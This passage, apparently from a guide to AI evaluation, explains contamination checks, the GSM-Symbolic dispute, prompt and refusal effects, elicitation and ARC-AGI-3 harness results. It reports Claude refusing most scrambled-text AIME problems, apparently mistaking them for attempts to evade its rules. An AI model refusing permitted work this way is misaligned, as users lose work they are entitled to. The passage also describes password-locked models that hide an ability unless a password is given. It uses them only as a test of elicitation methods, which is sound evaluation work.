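2. **Generate variants.** Discard any whose answer equals the original one. With 15 apples and 3 more, for example, Ana still ends up with 13.
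3. **Verify the answers.** Someone who has not seen the intended solution should solve each variant. If a program writes the variants, it needs checks too. Golsefid's checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates.
4. **Match the difficulty.** Keep the number of steps and the size of the numbers similar, and compare how well people do on both versions.
5. **Score in pairs.** Run each original and its variant in the same configuration. Record whether both are right, both wrong, or only one right, and whether a wrong answer on the variant is the original answer.
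6. **Report the difference with its uncertainty.** Calculate the standard error from the pairs, and group the variants that come from the same original.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) provides data for the last two steps. Kutakh gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of problems, each made up of a GSM8K original and a variant from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers. With written reasoning, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants. It solved only the original in 18 pairs, only the variant in 5, and both or neither in the other 977.

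The difference is 13 in 1,000, or 1.3 percentage points. Its standard error, calculated from the pairs, is 0.48 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2 points. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, although GSM-Symbolic builds its variants from only 100 original questions. Even so, changing the names and numbers had little effect on this model's accuracy.

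### Writing a new test of the same kind

Researchers can also write new questions to the same specification instead of changing old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 remained after a second person had solved them independently, and a quality audit reduced these to 1,375. Zhang and colleagues then dropped more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both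 tests, which suggests that the new problems were not harder for models either.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even a model with an inflated score had learned something general.

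A new test does not depend on the original wording and can cover situations that no template would produce. But its problems are not paired with the original ones, so it cannot show which items a model recalled, and small gaps are harder to detect. If each test has about 1,200 problems and a model scores near 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. A new test in the same style also cannot show whether a model's method works only on that style. Publishing the problems would mean the test was no longer new, which is why Zhang and colleagues initially withheld theirs.

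### Looking for the test in the model

Other checks look for traces of the test items directly.

| Check | What the evaluator does | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | searches the training data, or the web as a substitute, for the item's wording | misses paraphrases and translations; does not show whether the model uses what it saw |
| Word likelihood | measures how probable the model finds the item's exact text | mistakes ordinary, predictable text for memorised text |
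| Added examples | measures how that probability changes when the prompt includes other items from the benchmark | misses answers that the model learned from differently worded copies |
| Masked text | hides a word or a wrong option and asks the model to restore it | mistakes a good guess for memory; misses a model that knows the answer but not the wording |

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the check with added examples, called CoDeC. Adding examples from the same benchmark usually makes a model more confident about an unseen item, but tends to disrupt its recall of a memorised item and lower its confidence. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. This check and the one based on word likelihood both need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not fully disclose.

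Zhang and colleagues compared how probable each model found the GSM8K text with the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps found the text fairly improbable. It may have learned GSM8K's reasoning steps indirectly, from another model that graded its solutions during training. A score can therefore be inflated without copies of the test in the training data. The Llemma models found the text very probable, and their published training data contained a few GSM8K items, but they showed almost no gap, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score.

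Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports an audit of six models on MMLU that combined a web search, reworded questions and masked text. The masked-text check flagged an average of 72.5% of the 513 questions per model, compared with a random baseline of 5%. DeepSeek-R1 partly restored the hidden options in 76.6% of questions, the highest rate of the six models. However, it never restored a hidden word exactly, and rewording the questions hardly lowered its score.

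A partial match is weak evidence of recall, because a capable model can often guess a plausible wrong option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the hidden-option check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three restored hidden options much less often in newly generated problems than in older benchmarks, but they still guessed some, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. The rate of restored options on new questions is therefore a fairer baseline than random guessing.

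## When does a lower score on changed questions have another cause?

A model may score lower on changed questions because it had memorised the original ones, because the new ones are harder or less clear, or by chance. Researchers have examined these possibilities most closely for GSM-Symbolic, the source of Kutakh's variants, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school problems. In 2024 its makers used it to argue that language models cannot reason logically. Later studies have found other explanations for much of their evidence.

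### The experiment and its conclusion

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 randomly chosen problems from the GSM8K test set into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems. The paper tested 21 open models of modest size and four from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight solved examples and asked the model to think step by step.

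In other versions, they made the problems longer or added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
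| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original questions. The median change across all 25 was a drop of about 6 percentage points. New numbers had a larger effect than new names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, and Gemma2-9b's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart.

The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried giving some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, but this did not help most of them.

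Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Their argument is strongest when it combines both results. A pupil who understands a problem can solve it with other names and numbers, and knows that small kiwis still count towards the total. A model that subtracts the small ones seems to have learned that phrases like "but five of them" usually call for subtraction. Contamination alone cannot explain this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed with new numbers but fell by 32 points with the irrelevant clause. They also doubted that more examples or further training would easily fix the problem.

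### How much of the variation is chance?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed the published scores. They first examined the variation between test sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the number it solves out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the gap between Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets.

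The real gaps are smaller than this formula predicts because all 50 sets use the same templates. If a model solves every version of one template and fails every version of another, neither template makes its score vary between sets. The formula also explains why scores varied more on longer problems, since the variance of a score depends on p(1 − p), which grows as accuracy falls from 95% towards 50%.

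Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's score on the originals with its average on the variants, using Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true success rates are equal. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Three models did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better.

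Two of those four results look doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same average and spread on the variants (25.6 ± 3.25), although their scores on the originals are 17 points apart. The averages and spreads for the two versions of Llama 3 8B also match each other. One row in each pair may be a copying error.

A drop can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. For a model that scores about 80%, the score on 100 originals has a standard error of 4 points, so this test would miss a true drop of 8 points about half the time. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested the models as a group, using one from each of seven families because related models tend to make similar mistakes. The overall drop was just significant when they used the largest model in each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

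Mirzadeh and colleagues' own test had found significant drops for most models, but it treated the score on the 100 originals as exact. In a later version of their paper, they reply that the results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, luck should play almost no part in a school problem, so a model that understood the original should solve every version that differs only in its names. Gemma2-9b did not solve every such version, which is good evidence that it was inconsistent. However, the inconsistency could come from slips in copying or calculation as well as from imitated solutions, so it does not show that the model was unable to reason.

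### Fifty versions of one problem

In a larger re-examination, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did new runs of 20 of the 21 open models on the originals and all 5,000 variants. Versions of one problem, like questions about one passage, are not independent, so they had to allow for this. A model that does not know how to apply a discount will probably fail all 50 versions of a discount problem.

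They dealt with this by giving each problem a random effect, in the kind of regression that NIST used to separate question difficulty from model ability:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·V + uⱼ

P is the probability of a correct answer. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b measures how much harder the variants are. The random effect uⱼ represents how much easier or harder problem j is than average, and the original and its 50 variants all share it. The regression assumes that these effects follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. The regression therefore compares variants with originals of the same baseline difficulty and does not treat each failure on the same hard problem as independent evidence.

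The problems varied very widely in difficulty. For the small model phi-2, the bell curve had a standard deviation of 2.48, so its odds of answering correctly were about 12 times (e^2.48) as high on a problem one standard deviation easier than average as on an average one.

New numbers may make one problem much harder and leave another unchanged, and the random effect does not account for the dependence this creates. Długosz and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which accounts for it. They drew 100 problems at random with replacement, kept each with all its variants, refitted the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the estimates shows how much they depend on which problems were in the test.

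Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the drop was significant for only eight. After correcting for the number of tests, Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop only for phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Chance could explain lower scores for 19 of 20 models, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain easier numbers than the variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants, whether or not it had memorised anything.

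Some scores in the new runs also differed greatly from those in the 2024 table. Gemma-7b's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama 3 8B's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6. These differences fit the suspicion of copying errors, though Długosz and colleagues suggest other causes, such as newer model files or small differences in the prompt. Gemma-2-2b scored 46% on the original questions in the first study and 24% in the second, so the model file and prompt can affect scores far more than changing the numbers does.

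### Larger numbers and other prompts

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the one template printed in full did not. The original problem has a total of 62 toys, while the template draws the total from a range of 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition and used the results to predict the effect on this template. They predicted that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with an actual drop of 5.9 points over the whole benchmark. The predicted drop for Llama 3 8B was less than 1 point.

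One template cannot represent all 100 templates, so Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the original problems and the variants. The variants contained larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants, depending on the size chosen.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed a slight increase in the size of the numbers but considered it harmless, because models rarely miscalculate with numbers this size. When they checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. If errors are independent, all four calculations in a four-step problem would be right 95.7% of the time at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. That would account for about 2 points of the model's drop, which was 7.9 points in the original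 study and 3.4 in the new one.

To separate the effect of larger numbers from other effects, Długosz and colleagues added "digit load" to the regression, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem. If Ana has 12 apples and buys 5, the digit load is 1.08 + 0.70, or about 1.8. If she has 120 and buys 50, it is about 3.8. With digit load included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Whether arithmetic errors count as failures of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Both groups of critics say they do not, because a model that chooses the right steps but adds wrongly has still understood the problem.

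The eight models also answered the questions under four other prompts. Two had differently worded worked examples, and two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of these four prompts. The clearest case is phi-2. Its score had dropped 20 points under the first prompt, but with the simpler programming prompt it rose from 63.0% on the original questions to 66.6% on the changed ones. The model could apparently set up the changed problems as well as the originals but often got the arithmetic wrong.

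Some vanished drops are less informative. When Llama 3 8B received the simpler reworded examples, it returned many empty answers and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, which left little room for a further drop on the variants. Mistral-7B-Instruct's drop shrank only from 8.5 to 5.8 points under one of the new prompts. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, but the two drops may not really differ.

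The effect of the prompt is also compatible with some memorisation. The eight standard examples appear in many published tests of GSM8K, and they might lead a model to recall solutions that it would not recall with other wording. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns for two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral. Their results are therefore consistent with recall in some small models from 2023 and 2024, but they do not support a conclusion about language models in general, and the study tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

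### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

Chance and larger numbers do not explain why scores drop when a question includes an irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models, which they considered the most interesting result in the debate.

Part of the effect comes from the extra digits and part from what the clause means. To separate the two, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares each irrelevant clause with a filler clause that contains the same number but does not suggest any calculation. In Ana's problem, "seven of the apples were green" might become "Ana lives at number seven". When models wrote out their working, the filler lowered accuracy by about 5 points, about half as much as the irrelevant clause did. Filler without any digits had no detectable effect.

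A model can miss the reference answer because it misinterprets a clause or because the clause is unclear. *GSM-Symbolic* contains examples of both. One problem asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is clearly a mistake because the question gives the current prices. Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The reference answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same if they assumed the donation was relevant to the question.

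In March 2026 researchers tested whether such ambiguity explains the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 of the clauses were usable. They gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell much as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117, accuracy was at most 2 points lower than without the clauses, and none of the differences was significant.

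The researchers concluded that models had reacted sensibly to information that might have mattered. The test has three weaknesses:

- **The clauses are not the original ones.** Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then took the test. A similar overall drop suggests that they resemble the 2024 clauses, but it does not show that the same share of those were ambiguous.
- **The auditors agreed poorly.** Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, whereas GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The drop disappeared under either audit, which is reassuring, but the two models clearly had different ideas of what counts as irrelevant.
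- **The audit may have kept the easy clauses.** If language models tend to mistake a certain kind of clause for relevant information, a model acting as auditor will probably make the same mistake and remove it. The remaining clauses are then the ones that models find easy to ignore.

The last and most serious weakness is that the audit may have removed real errors along with unclear questions. In one rejected clause, an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", a detail many people would ignore when asked about today's price. This resembles the problem about Liam, where o1-preview was simply wrong.

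With 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points. All three models can ignore an irrelevant clause when its irrelevance is obvious, including GPT-4o, which did so badly in 2024. This contradicts the claim that models turn every number in a problem into a calculation. Researchers could find out how many of the other errors were reasonable by asking people to solve the 945 problems without seeing the reference answers. If most people also subtracted the number in a clause, the clause was unclear.

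### When the model declines to answer

Other changes keep a problem's meaning and alter only how its text looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For example, they reversed the letters of each word ("Ana has 12 apples" becomes "anA sah 21 selppa"), mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained nearly every change and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem.

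Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude's drop was almost the same as the 53% for Nemotron-7B, a far smaller open model. Golikov and colleagues looked at the replies and found that Claude had refused most of the prompts with scrambled characters, so the similar averages don't show that the two models were equally fragile. The researchers suspect that Claude's safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around its rules, since people do scramble text for that purpose.

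For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 55% of problems and solves 95% of the rest would score 43%. The refusals would lower its score by 52 points without making it any worse at mathematics.

Refusals also do not show that the model could have solved the problems. Claude refused mainly when the characters were scrambled, and its answers to the other prompts provide little evidence of whether it can decode such text, so the test did not measure this ability in Claude. An evaluator who leaves out the refusals may overestimate the model, because the remaining prompts are easier.

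Even for models that answer, the drop reflects both how well they restore the text and how well they solve the problem, since a mistake in restoring the text carries into the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so some answers may have been marked wrong only because decoding left too few tokens for the solution.

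### When the score hardly moves

Evaluators can also misread a score that stays steady. If a model still answers a question correctly with half its words removed, it might seem to recognise the question from its training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this idea in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with eight language models and some older systems.

Researchers removed all the nouns from tests in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then measured how much of the performance above chance remained. Random guessing among three answers scores 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps (70 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 65%. Systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, a widely used test of this kind, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models.

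Memorisation is one possible explanation, as MNLI is old and easy to find online. Another is that MNLI contains cues to the answer, because the people who wrote its contradictions often used words like "not" and "never". Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar" and the second is "The man is not making any music." Without the nouns, the second becomes "The is not making any", and "not" still points to a contradiction.

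Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested both explanations. The training data of the OLMo models is public, so they could look up which test sentences appeared in it. If memory were the reason, removing words should lower scores less on those sentences than on the others. Across 80 comparisons, there was no consistent difference. Only seven were statistically significant, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

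The evidence for cues was stronger. A simple program that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the right answer 54% of the time on MNLI. The three language models that did best on MNLI without nouns lost less accuracy on the items this program got right than on the others. This difference reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not".

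They then built 368 new items from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, the order was again reversed, and the models kept more of their performance on the items that avoided the cues. Since the models kept about as much of their performance on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, memorisation is not needed to explain the steady scores.

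The evidence is weaker for the models that the researchers could reach only through a provider. These models showed the effect of cues on the new items but mostly not on MNLI, and they may have memorised MNLI. Two language models wrote the new items, most of which had only one human checker, and the items without cues also differ in other ways, such as length. Still, the models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without cues when the text was complete. They can therefore draw the inference without cues, but a high score on MNLI does not show whether they did so there.

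In the same study, a model's preference for one answer made a drop look larger than it was. With the nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, and its raw accuracy suggested that it kept only 22% of its performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest-scoring answer, and the figure rose to 49%. The shift towards one answer therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent loss.

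### Checking the rival explanations

Several of these causes can affect the same test. Before attributing a drop to recall, an evaluator should run the checks below and look for direct signs of recall, such as the model giving the old answer to the new question.

| Rival explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | most of the drops in GSM-Symbolic | Compare variants with their own originals, resample whole problems, and correct for the number of models. |
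| Harder items | larger numbers in the variants | Match the size of the numbers and the number of steps, or let the model calculate with a program. |
| Ambiguity | loaves that the buyer plans to donate | Have people solve the changed items without seeing the reference answers. |
| Format | text in columns instead of rows | Run originals and variants under several prompts, and try the new format on questions the model finds easy. |
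| Refusal | Claude 4.6 Opus and scrambled text | Count refusals, empty replies and cut-off replies separately from wrong answers. |
| Preference for one answer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro without nouns | Compare how often each answer appears before and after the change, and correct for the shift. |
| Dataset cues | "not" in MNLI's contradictions | Test with part of each question missing, then write new items with and without the cues. |

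## Does failing a test show that a model cannot do the task?

The causes that lower a score on changed questions can also reduce it to zero. Suppose an evaluator gives M, the invented model that looks for errors in spreadsheets, one very difficult workbook, and M never finds the error. She has learned that M failed in one configuration within a certain number of attempts. To claim that M cannot do the task, she has to rule out both bad luck and the possibility that M would have succeeded with a better prompt, tool or setting.

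### How many failures are enough?

Suppose M has a 1% chance of finding the error on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 20 attempts (0.99²⁰) and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). So an evaluator who stops after 20 attempts will probably report that M cannot find the error, while one who makes 100 will probably report that it can.

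A 1% success rate can be useful if correct answers are easy to recognise. A programmer whose code has to pass automatic tests can run a model 100 times and keep any version that passes. But an accountant who has to check 100 suggested errors by hand may save no time compared with looking for the error herself.

To find out what 20 failures rule out, the evaluator calculates the highest success rate p that would still produce them 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. M's chance of success per attempt could be anywhere from zero to about 14%, so the 20 failures don't show that it is zero. For larger numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%.

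This limit applies to a single workbook. If M fails once on each of 20 different workbooks, the 14% limit applies to its average success rate over all workbooks of that kind. M might still solve a tenth of these workbooks on every attempt, since a model that did so and always failed the rest would fail all 20 randomly chosen workbooks 12% of the time.

The formula also applies only to failures caused by chance. If the evaluator's software cuts off the bottom half of the workbook, M will fail the 300th attempt for the same reason as the first.

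### Trying to make the model succeed

Elicitation addresses causes of failure that more attempts would not reveal. The evaluator starts with the best available version of the model. She lets it write out its reasoning and gives it a way to keep track of long tasks and suitable tools, usually including a command line. If it follows instructions poorly, she may give it some extra training. Then she runs the development items, reads the record of every failed attempt and sorts the failures by cause.

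| Cause | Example | What happens in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Easily fixed | M stops and waits for an accountant to open the next sheet, although nobody is there | The evaluator fixes the problem and runs the item again |
| Real limit | M misunderstands how a depreciation formula works | The failure stands |
| Trade-off | M checks every cell so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The evaluator follows the rule she chose on the development items |

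Easily fixed failures are typically ones that an attentive person who knows no accounting could spot and correct, that the model repeats in the same direction, and that one general fix resolves on almost any task. Refusals are usually easy to fix, as are bugs in the scaffold and answers that a model submits unchecked with most of its budget unused. A real limit has no obvious fix. The evaluator should still try to overcome it on the development items, with better tools or more training, but may not patch it once the final test has begun.

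Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. Telling M to hurry would make it use fewer tokens on this workbook but cause careless mistakes on the next.

She repeats the cycle until she has dealt with the most important causes, or until each fix only uncovers new ones. After the final test, a second person reads the failed runs to check how she sorted them. A much higher score on the development items than on the final ones suggests that she tuned the setup too closely to the development items. She can also try her method on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If her method misses an ability that she knows is there, its failure to find one in M is weak evidence that M lacks it.

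This procedure is more generous than the plan for the accounting firm, which counted refusals as wrong. The firm wanted to know how M would perform in its office, whereas elicitation is meant to find out what somebody could get M to do. She may overestimate M if she counts refusals as successes without rerunning those items. The sorting also relies more on evaluators' experience than on experiments, and two careful people may disagree about whether a failure has an easy fix.

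### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, can depend heavily on an easy fix. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys to press or cells to click, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that ten members of the public tried each game, and that it kept only games that at least two of them completed.

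The score measures efficiency and gives later levels more weight. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person, so finishing a level just within that limit earns about 4%.

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Every finished level earns at least about 4%, so it can have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight, which means it was failing at the games and not just playing them slowly.

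Even then, there was evidence that the setup mattered. The ARC Prize Foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, around a few public games. One raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that models could read the grid well enough and that specially built scaffolds did not carry over to unfamiliar games. In the terms of the table above, such a scaffold is a trade-off. The foundation kept such scaffolds out of the official results because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the scaffold.

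In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how such a capable model could solve fewer than one in ten games that people beat fairly easily. The figure is not a share of games solved, but the low score was still puzzling, including to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game anew each turn from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

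OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. This looks like an easily fixed failure, since the settings contain no knowledge of the games and would help with almost any long task.

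According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the distinction between general settings that any customer can use, which he regards as fair, and scaffolds made for the benchmark, which he regards as off limits. The comparison in the article's title is less sound, because OpenAI's 38.3% is from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the official games, which are harder.

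ARC Prize now reports both setups. The table follows OpenAI's models on the official games.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, so the same model's score on the same games depended heavily on the setup and the amount of reasoning.

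### What does the adapted setup show?

The adapted setup shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games. It therefore lost the 30 points in the standard setup because of limits on what it could carry over between turns, not because it couldn't discover the rules. The adapted setup is arguably also closer to how people took the test, since they kept their memory between moves.

The standard score is still informative. It measures how well a model performs when it can keep only the notes it writes, under the same conditions for every company's models. A model that loses 30 points there has a real weakness in those conditions, which matters to anyone who plans to use it without its maker's memory features.

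The result in the adapted setup does not show that the models available in March could have done as well. With similar settings in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier games. Within the standard setup, OpenAI's models went from 0.2% to 70.3%, so most of the progress came from the models. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many people mistakenly compared its 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made the same mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

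A perfect score on the games also does not show that a model can do other kinds of tasks. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. It also acknowledges that its staff were wrong to think, before the launch, that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

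### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a word when tired still knows the language. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, applies a similar distinction to AI, using the example of a dog taking a written intelligence test. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. An evaluator has to know what else a test demands to infer an ability from its score.

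Critics can abuse this distinction, because they can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand. Two disputes about language models concern when doing so is justified.

The first concerns puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) gave GPT-3 these and other analogy problems and found that it matched or beat university students on most of them. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then changed the alphabet by swapping some letters or replacing them all with symbols, and printed the new order in the prompt. People still did well, while the GPT models did much worse.

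Lewis and Mitchell's case is strong because the abstract rule stayed the same when the alphabet changed. Someone who understands "replace the last item with its successor" can apply it to any ordered list. The models could mostly name the next letter in the new alphabet when asked directly, so they had not simply misread the instructions, and their skill seemed tied to the alphabet they knew.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require finding letters in an unfamiliar list and counting places accurately, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. Code can do the counting, but the model first has to work out which rule to program, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule. The result does not support the claim about GPT-3, which could not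 run code. People solved the puzzles without code, so there is still a real difference in how flexibly people and these models apply a rule unaided.

### Puzzles that were too long, or had no solution

The second dispute began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The team, which included four of the people who created GSM-Symbolic, tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move.

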